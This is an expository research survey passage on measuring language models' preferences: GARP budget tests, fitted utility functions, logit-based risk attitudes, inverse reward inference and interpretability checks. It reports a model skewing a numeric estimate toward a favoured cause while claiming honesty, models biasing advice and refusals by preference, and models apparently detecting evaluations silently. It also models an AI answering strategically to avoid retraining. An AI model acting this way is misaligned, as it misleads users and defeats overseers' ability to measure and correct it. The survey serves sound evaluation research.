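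This cautious rule works well when the disagreement is about harm. The admissions chatbot would probably still leave out the grant information if it followed this rule, because most of the students would rather not see it.

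## Whether language models' choices fit a stable utility function

Researchers can ask a language model the same kinds of comparison questions that developers usually ask people, and treat its answers as evidence of what the model itself prefers. They mostly use two designs. In one, the model spends a budget under different sets of prices, and the researchers test its purchases against GARP. In the other, it chooses between pairs of described outcomes, and they fit a utility function to its choices. A model can answer thousands of questions without remembering its earlier answers, so researchers can easily test whether its preferences change when the questions are reworded.

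### Spending a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 randomly drawn sets of prices. Depending on the version, the goods were payoffs from two risky assets, money today and in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times. In each version, between 81 and 95 of the runs had no GARP violations, and the average efficiency index was at least 0.997. People who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

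A simple rule is enough to pass this test, even though 99.9% of simulated random shoppers violated GARP. Always spending half the points on each good, for example, maximises the product of the two quantities, so it never violates GARP. GPT-3.5 instead spent more on whichever good was cheaper, but it seems to have used almost the same rule in all four versions of the task. In the utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted, the weight on one of the two goods was always between 0.50 and 0.51, so the goods counted almost equally. For people, that weight ranged from 0.51 to 0.74. A model that trades off meat against tomatoes just as it trades off its own income against a stranger's may be applying a formula for dividing points, or it may prefer balanced bundles, and its choices could satisfy GARP in either case.

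The high scores also depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues quoted the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average index fell to 0.70 for the choices involving a stranger and to about 0.9 for the others. Offering 11 bundles from each budget line as a list lowered the average to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores also fell, but by less.

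### What a harder budget test needs

With two goods, any violation of GARP includes a pair of purchases that contradict each other, so a two-good test can't reveal inconsistencies that appear only in longer chains of purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests that GARP may be harder for language models to satisfy in richer settings.

Adding goods alone makes the test easier to pass. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of budgets, a random shopper's probability of passing approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In its example with two budgets, the shopper passes 82% of the time with two goods and 95% with three. A shopper fails only when choices form a cycle, which requires each bundle in it to be affordable at the prices of another purchase. When a shopper spreads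 spending at random over many goods, each bundle's cost at other prices is close to average, and those averages can't all be low enough to complete a cycle. With prices as varied as in real grocery data, a random shopper facing ten budgets passes more than 90% of the time once there are nine goods.

Random choices are less likely to pass a test that has more budgets, prices that make the budgets cross more often, or a stricter hypothesis. With 24 goods and ten budgets, a random shopper satisfies GARP 99.96% of the time. If the shopper's purchases must also satisfy GARP within each of six groups of four goods, the rate falls to 7%.

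Scores from different tests aren't comparable for the same reason. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reanalyses an experiment with three goods and 50 budgets, in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP and the average index was 0.870. GPT-3.5's lead over people who did the same 25 tasks is therefore better evidence than its lead over people in other studies.

Other tests have found language models' choices less consistent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models expert roles such as "economist" substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. A 2026 study by Tak and others found widespread violations of the axioms behind expected utility, although models that reasoned for longer did much better.

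### Choosing between described outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used the second design on 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry, in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu(x)$ and normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2(x)$:

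$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{v}\big),\qquad d=\mu(x)-\mu(y),\qquad v=\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fit a utility function better. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also calculated exchange rates from the fitted utilities, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

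Utility functions also fit newer models' choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to choices about religions, animals, countries and policies made by seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but this doesn't show whether they predict anything besides more answers of the same kind.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that this evidence for coherence comes from stated preferences, since the model only reports which description it prefers. It also cites research that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences. The objection about stated preferences applies in part to the budget tasks too, because GPT-3.5 did not receive the meat or tomatoes it chose.

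*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model has one ranking plus noise. Suppose a model answers from three rankings equally often: $a,b,c$; $b,c,a$; and $c,a,b$. It will prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$, each two-thirds of the time. No Thurstonian model can reproduce this, because it would require $\mu(a) > \mu(b) > \mu(c) > \mu(a)$. The paper finds that real models' inconsistencies have more structure than independent noise would produce, even when the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed.

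These structured inconsistencies are compatible with 94% accuracy. Most pairs in a varied list contain outcomes that differ widely in utility, so a single ranking predicts those choices correctly. The inconsistencies can all occur among outcomes of about equal utility.

### Reading preferences from output scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure the strength of a preference more directly. Before a language model produces a token (a word or part of one), it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token by the Boltzmann rule, with the scores as the values and $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$. The temperature $\tau$ is a setting that controls how random the output is. An agent with these scores as its utilities and the econometricians' random taste shocks would choose with the same probabilities,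 so economists can interpret the scores as utilities. They have to infer people's utilities from choices, but they can read the scores for "A" and "B" after a single question if the model is open, meaning that anyone can inspect its internal computation.

This equivalence holds whatever the model is doing. If somebody asks which of two cities is the capital of France, the score for the right answer also counts as a utility. The scores deserve to be called preferences only if they behave like preferences, so Buchanan and Foster tested this with six diagnostics. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Seven of the models were open. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they relied mainly on repeated answers. Each diagnostic has a maximum score of 1:

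| Diagnostic | What it tests | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| completeness | the model answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758 to 1 |
| reflexivity | it is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios | 0 to 0.836 |
| monotonicity | it favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 for all |
| transitivity | its choices among three portfolios don't form a cycle | 0.857 to 1 |
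| continuity | as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1 for all |
| independence of irrelevant alternatives | adding a clearly worse third portfolio doesn't change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 for transitivity. The perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity are less impressive than they look, because the monotonicity test requires only comparing two pairs of numbers, and the continuity test starts from one endpoint that the model already ranks above the comparison portfolio and one that it already ranks below.

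Buchanan and Foster also removed the effect of position before calculating most of these scores. Suppose the log-odds in favour of "A" are 3, and fall to 1 when the portfolios swap places. Half the difference, 1, is the effect of the portfolios, and the remaining 2 of the original 3 comes from being labelled "A". The high transitivity scores therefore describe choices averaged over both orders, which may differ from what a user would see after asking once.

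Position mattered most when the portfolios were nearly equal in value. Among the open models, it never determined the choice in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It determined the choice in 14% of comparisons where one portfolio had the higher return and the other the lower risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal. The 14% figure, from the appendix, contradicts a claim elsewhere in the paper that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical.

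The scores for irrelevant alternatives also need careful interpretation, because they penalise models with strong preferences. Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in the log-odds. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 0.16. But one percentage point of expected return changed Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.039. Adding the third portfolio therefore had the same effect as a change in expected return of roughly 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama. By that measure, Llama was arguably more easily swayed, even though it had the best score.

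### How much risk the models accept

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return $m$ and standard deviation $s$ has the value

$$V=m-\rho\,(m^2+s^2),$$

where $\rho$ measures risk aversion. The log-odds between two portfolios are then a scale factor times the difference in $V$. Every model had a positive $\rho$, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Given a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 20% and a 10% return with one of 35%, a model with $\rho=0.003$ values them at 4.7 and 6.0 and favours the riskier one. At $\rho=0.011$ the values are 1.2 and −4.6, so the model favours the safer one.

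Rewording the question could change $\rho$ by more than switching to a different model did:

| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

When the portfolios appeared in a compact table, Llama's estimated risk aversion fell from the second highest of the twelve models to almost zero, but its behaviour changed much less. In the example above, the estimates imply that it would choose the riskier portfolio 46% of the time with the original wording and 52% of the time with the table. Because both probabilities were close to even, a small shift in its scores produced a large shift in the estimate.

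Letting models reason before answering increased the position bias in the four models tested this way, even relative to the effect of expected return. For Llama, the bias was equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points of return without reasoning and about 14 with it. All four were small open models, so this may not hold for larger models trained to reason at length.

### A test with a known answer

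Nobody knows a language model's true attitude to risk, so an estimate of it is hard to check. Buchanan and Foster therefore trained known attitudes into two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They made one nearly indifferent to risk, with a target $\rho$ of 0.0001, and gave the other a target of 0.0045. On choices that neither version had seen in training, their estimator gave 0.000087 and 0.00456. By the reported standard errors, both targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper places them inside. The differences between the estimates and the targets are too small for this to matter much.

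This is good evidence that the estimator works when the model has a utility function of the assumed form. It also shows that the training carried over to new portfolios. But the training directly adjusted the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" to match the formula for $V$, and the estimator then fitted the same formula to the same gap, with only one unknown number to estimate.

The test doesn't show that the method could find an arbitrary objective. If somebody trained a model to minimise the chance of losing money, the estimator would still produce a value for $\rho$, and the observer could tell that the formula was wrong only from a poorer fit. In a more convincing test, one team would train a model to pursue an objective and another team would try to find that objective without knowing its form.

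The trained models also did well on the diagnostics, with reflexivity scores of about 0.99, but their training had explicitly rewarded passing them. An earlier pair of models, trained without most of those rewards, is more informative. Their estimated attitudes to risk also matched the targets, yet they scored only 0.59 and 0.36 for independence of irrelevant alternatives. A model can therefore have a stable, measurable attitude to risk when it compares two portfolios, yet change its choice between them when a third is added.

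### No stable preference, or a noisy measurement?

That result supports the view that sensitivity to context is a fault in the measurement. People's choices also depend on wording, and economists don't usually conclude that people have no preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that models' judgements depart significantly from any single utility in dollars and depend on how the question is asked, but suggests comparing this inconsistency with that of the people whose judgements the models stand in for. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and rephrased questions. Abels and colleagues take the measurement view and fit one utility function to fifteen choice tests combined, using a Boltzmann rule and occasional random answers to account for the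 inconsistencies.

But a noise term can absorb inconsistencies whatever their cause. If wording only added noise, the errors would cancel out over many wordings, and a utility function fitted to one wording would predict choices under another. GPT-3.5's budget choices fail this test. Under the original price format, the model reliably bought less of a good as its relative price rose. With the prices quoted the other way round, that relationship almost disappeared for risky assets and for money over time, and reversed slightly for money shared with a stranger. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model defaulted to an even split, a common phrase in text about allocations. If so, averaging the two formats would mix a preference with a habit and would not accurately describe either.

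A model could have one stable utility function when playing a cautious pensioner and a different one when playing a day trader. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one fixed role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This is a fair test of coherence, but an observer who wants to know a deployed model's objective has to test it in the role it will play. Chen and colleagues found that changing the stated age, sex, education or ethnicity of GPT-3.5's character affected neither its consistency nor its estimated preferences, whereas Wen's expert roles reduced consistency.

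*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats revealed preference tests of language models as diagnostics whose results depend on the prompt, model and domain, not as evidence of a stable utility function. This view seems right for GPT-3.5 and for Llama's attitude to risk. It may be too pessimistic about Gemma 4, whose estimate barely changed between wordings, and about choices between options of very different value, where the models are much more consistent.

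Exchange rates are harder to defend, because they depend on the point at which the model is indifferent, and that is where position and wording have the most influence. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve $a\ln N+b$ to the utility of $N$ lives in each country. If two countries share the same slope $a$, the number of lives in the first that equal one life in the second is

$$N=\exp\big((b_2-b_1)/a\big).$$

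With $a=0.3$, a wording that shifted one country's utility by 0.69 would change the exchange rate tenfold.

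## Whether a language model acts on the objective inferred from it

A utility function fitted to a language model's choices usually predicts its other choices of the same kind. If the function describes an objective, it should also predict what the model does in situations that weren't used to fit it, such as writing an essay, advising a user or working through a task. Rewording the question is not enough to test this, because the model is still choosing between two descriptions. In CoinRun, an objective that fitted the agent's behaviour on every training level stopped predicting it when the coin was moved.

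### Offering a model what it prefers

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a test of this kind on seven models, whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The researchers asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

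Over 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so this is consistent with no effect. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| preferred outcome | less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| plea to perform well | no plea | 76.8% |
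| "world-class" writer | "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| harmful cause | no cause | 40.5% |

A plea to perform well added an average of 66 words to the reports on technical failures, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant benefit from the preferred outcome, but with at most 300 comparisons each, these tests could easily have missed a small benefit. After correction for 28 tests, the preferred outcome would have needed to win about 59% of the time to reach significance. The pooled average is more informative. Even at the top of its confidence interval, the preferred outcome's effect on the log-odds of winning is only about an eighth of the plea's.

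### Advice, refusals and estimates

Preferences do carry over to some other behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured the preferences of five frontier models by two independent methods and found them highly consistent. They then looked for effects on three kinds of behaviour, without telling the models to act on their preferences:

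- All five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, to simulated users whose own priorities sometimes matched and sometimes didn't.
- All five refused requests more often when these concerned entities they preferred less.
- Effects on task performance were mixed. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate for preferred entities, by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed no significant relationship. On complex tasks that the models carried out as agents, the researchers found no evidence of any effect.

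Recommending a charity is similar to saying which charity one prefers, so the result for advice shows only that preferences carry over to a closely related task. The result still matters because users may act on the advice.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' preferences affected answers that should not have depended on them. In one test, a user asks for an accurate estimate of some quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet under which they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows that it started at 54 million and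 revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly asserting that it was giving an honest estimate.

In most of their tests, Betley and colleagues infer a model's values from the same behaviour that the values are supposed to explain, so these tests don't show whether preferences measured in one setting predict behaviour in another. One of their experiments does. The researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and, in a separate conversation, asked them to choose at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could have used to make a random choice.

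Betley and colleagues also report, from an exploratory experiment, that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The AI Security Institute's study, by contrast, found no effect on agentic tasks. The difference is a reason to test more kinds of task before concluding that preferences never affect effort.

A language model's choices in one strategic game may predict its choices in another better than its answers to standard preference tests do. Abels and colleagues compared 15 of these tests with three games about contributing to a common pot, averting a shared disaster and managing a shared resource. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. Part of this consistency may come from the prompts, since the researchers told each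 language model to adopt one of 24 sets of priorities. An instruction to care about the environment could influence a language model's choices in all three games even if it had no lasting objective of its own.

### Why the incentives may have failed

There are at least three possible reasons why preferred outcomes didn't improve the models' writing. The models may have no general objective behind their choices, they may have a weak one, or they may not have treated the sponsor's offer as a real incentive.

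The models evidently processed the offer, because harmful causes made their writing worse. Letting them reason before writing an essay didn't make preferred outcomes any more effective. But they may not have believed that the sponsor existed. A model can follow an instruction to try hard in a contest it takes to be fictional, and it can write worse for a harmful cause because developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests. The giraffe bet is some evidence against this explanation, since it sounds at least as contrived and still changed the models' answers. However, a model's answer in the bet determines where the money goes, while a better essay only improves the chance of winning against unknown competitors.

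If the models had a weak objective, larger stakes should have produced larger effects. The researchers found no such trend as the utility gap between the two outcomes grew or as the preferred outcome became more valuable. Even with 1,000 lives to save, the models wrote no better than in a contest with no stated outcome. They were capable of better writing, since the plea easily beat a standard prompt, which the preferred outcomes failed to do. A weak objective could still exist, but its effect on these tasks would have to be very small.

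The simplest explanation of the writing results is that the model has no general objective. A model could learn to favour certain things when it evaluates or recommends them without learning to work harder for them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* argues that preferences which seem misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. This is only limited reassurance, because a model can do harm without extra effort, by giving biased advice or refusing to help some people more often than others. The giraffe estimates and the supposedly random picks also suggest that the tendency to favour certain things reaches well beyond explicit questions about preferences.

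### Recovering the reward used in training

IRL methods can work from a model's ordinary output, without asking the model about its preferences. Researchers have mainly tested these methods by trying to recover a reward they already know.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then treated each trained model's output as an expert's demonstrations and toxic output from the original model as the inferior alternative. They used a max-margin method to look for a reward that scored the demonstrations higher. This reward was a weighted sum of features from the original model's internal representation of the text.

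The inferred rewards classified test sentences as toxic or harmless with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. This slightly exceeded the accuracy of the classifier that had supplied the real reward, so the method found a good measure of toxicity but didn't reproduce that reward exactly. The researchers also gave the method much of the answer by building the comparison around toxic and harmless text. An auditor who didn't know what a model had been trained to do would first have to guess which property to look for.

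The method also produced a different reward function for the smaller model on each of 60 passes through the training procedure. Eight of these performed similarly well, but some gave large rewards to harmless text while others gave large penalties to toxic text. Part of this difference may be only a constant added to every reward, which does not change how the texts rank. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits their purpose, but it is little help to an auditor who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

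A second test is to train a fresh copy of the original model on the inferred reward. For the smaller model, this cut the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the real reward. For the larger model, it cut the probability from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the real reward. The match for the larger model is close but was easy to achieve, because the real reward had little effect on that model.

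In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They apply the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of texts, treating the trained model's text as the preferred one, and update the distribution with each of five rounds of data. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's text higher in 75 to 77% of pairs for toxicity and about 73% for helpfulness.

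Their experiment also shows that an inferred reward can fit the data and still fail in use. When they trained a model on the estimate from the first round, it produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words because they have no real content. Training on estimates from later rounds produced coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real reward did.

Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing of the distribution as a reduction in the ambiguity of IRL. They measure the distribution's volume by the log-determinant of its covariance. For a model with a billion parameters, this fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five, while accuracy went from about 76% to 75%. The measure adds up the changes in all the weights, so the change in each weight is much smaller than the total suggests. This model represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if the reward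 has one weight for each, the average variance of a weight fell by only about 29%. The calculation also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. More data can make an observer confident about the weights even if the real reward has some other form.

The distribution was more useful for detecting texts affected by irrelevant keywords in the prompt. When the researchers inserted such keywords, the inferred reward was more uncertain for the resulting texts. In pairs of one affected and one clean text, this uncertainty identified the affected one 86 to 88% of the time, compared with 55 to 58% for an ordinary toxicity score.

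*IR³* (2026) describes a related method that learns to tell the trained model's answer apart from several by the original model. Under its assumptions, the method recovers the same reward that direct preference optimisation implies. This reward depends on how much more likely training made each answer. Such a reward exists for any two models that can produce the same answers, so finding one doesn't show that the trained model is pursuing anything.

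These IRL methods compare a model before and after training to estimate what the training encouraged, whereas a choice test estimates how the finished model ranks described outcomes, including rankings its developers never intended. Even an exact copy of the training reward wouldn't reveal which goal the model had learned, as CoinRun showed.

### Choices that affect training

All these inferences assume that a model chooses an answer for the sake of the answer itself. But an agent that expects its choices to affect its training may give answers it otherwise wouldn't, to avoid a change that would make it act against its present objective.

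Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if people do best by acting on their real preferences. An auction in which the winner pays their own bid is not incentive-compatible. Somebody who values a painting at \$100 gains nothing by winning it for \$100, so they bid less, and their bid understates its value to them. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, this bidder can do no better than to bid \$100.

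For an agent in training, let $u(a)$ be the immediate value of answer $a$, $p$ the probability it assigns to developers training on that answer, and $C(a)$ the value, by its present objective, of the consequences of that training. The agent then compares answers by

$$u(a)+p\,C(a).$$

Suppose the agent prefers answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, but expects to lose 4 units if it is trained on A and none if it is trained on B. If $p$ is the probability that its answer will be used for training, choosing A is better only when $p$ is below 1/4. If the agent believes during a test that $p=1/2$, B looks better by 1, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta=1$ will choose B 73% of the time. An observer who ignores training will infer that the agent prefers B by 1, the opposite of its preference. In deployment, if the agent believes nobody will train on its answers, it will choose A 73%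 of the time.

Asking the same question more often doesn't separate the two terms, because the choices reveal only their sum. The observer would have to change what the agent expects. Economists often give survey answers real consequences by picking one question at random and paying people according to their answer. Here the developers would instead need to remove the answers' consequences for training, and a promise not to train on certain answers is enough only if the agent believes it.

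This problem arises only if a model understands how it is trained, links its answers to that process and cares about the result. Incentives failed in the writing contests, which is a reason to doubt that the models tested there routinely do all three, but those experiments didn't vary what the models expected about training. A model may also learn to give the same answers without considering the consequences, simply because training rewards answers that developers like. In either case, its answers may not show what it would do where that training has less influence.

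### Evidence from inside the model

The proof that any objective can fit an agent's behaviour doesn't apply to an observer who can also examine how the agent reaches its decisions. For a language model, the observer needs evidence from the computation that precedes the output scores, because the scores, which Buchanan and Foster read as utilities, carry the same information as the frequencies of the model's choices.

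Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a preliminary example. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a statement of harmful intent came before each question. The wrong answers alone don't show whether the model had lost track of the right answer or was failing to use it. The researchers found that an internal feature associated with refusal was drawing attention away from the right answer. Suppressing that feature restored accuracy to 93%, so the model still had the information it needed. A similar mechanism might explain why harmful causes led to worse writing, although that experiment used other models. The finding doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a goal of preventing harm or had only learned a refusal response.

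A more general tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe in words a snapshot of the model's activity, and another copy to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers check important findings by other methods.

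Researchers tested the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with it, and those with the tool did better than those without. Some succeeded without access to the model's training data. This is a harder test than recovering a planted attitude to risk with a known formula. But an objective instilled deliberately may leave clearer traces than one that develops unnoticed, so success here doesn't guarantee success with an ordinary model.

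The tool can also provide evidence about what a model expects. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Expecting an evaluation is different from expecting to be trained on the answers, but either could make a model behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Developers may come to rely more on interpretability tools as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate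 internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Even an imperfect tool could improve the choice tests. Researchers could check whether a model's preferences change when its internal activity suggests it expects an evaluation, then suppress that activity and repeat the questions. If the answers changed, the original choices would be poor evidence of what the model would choose in ordinary use.
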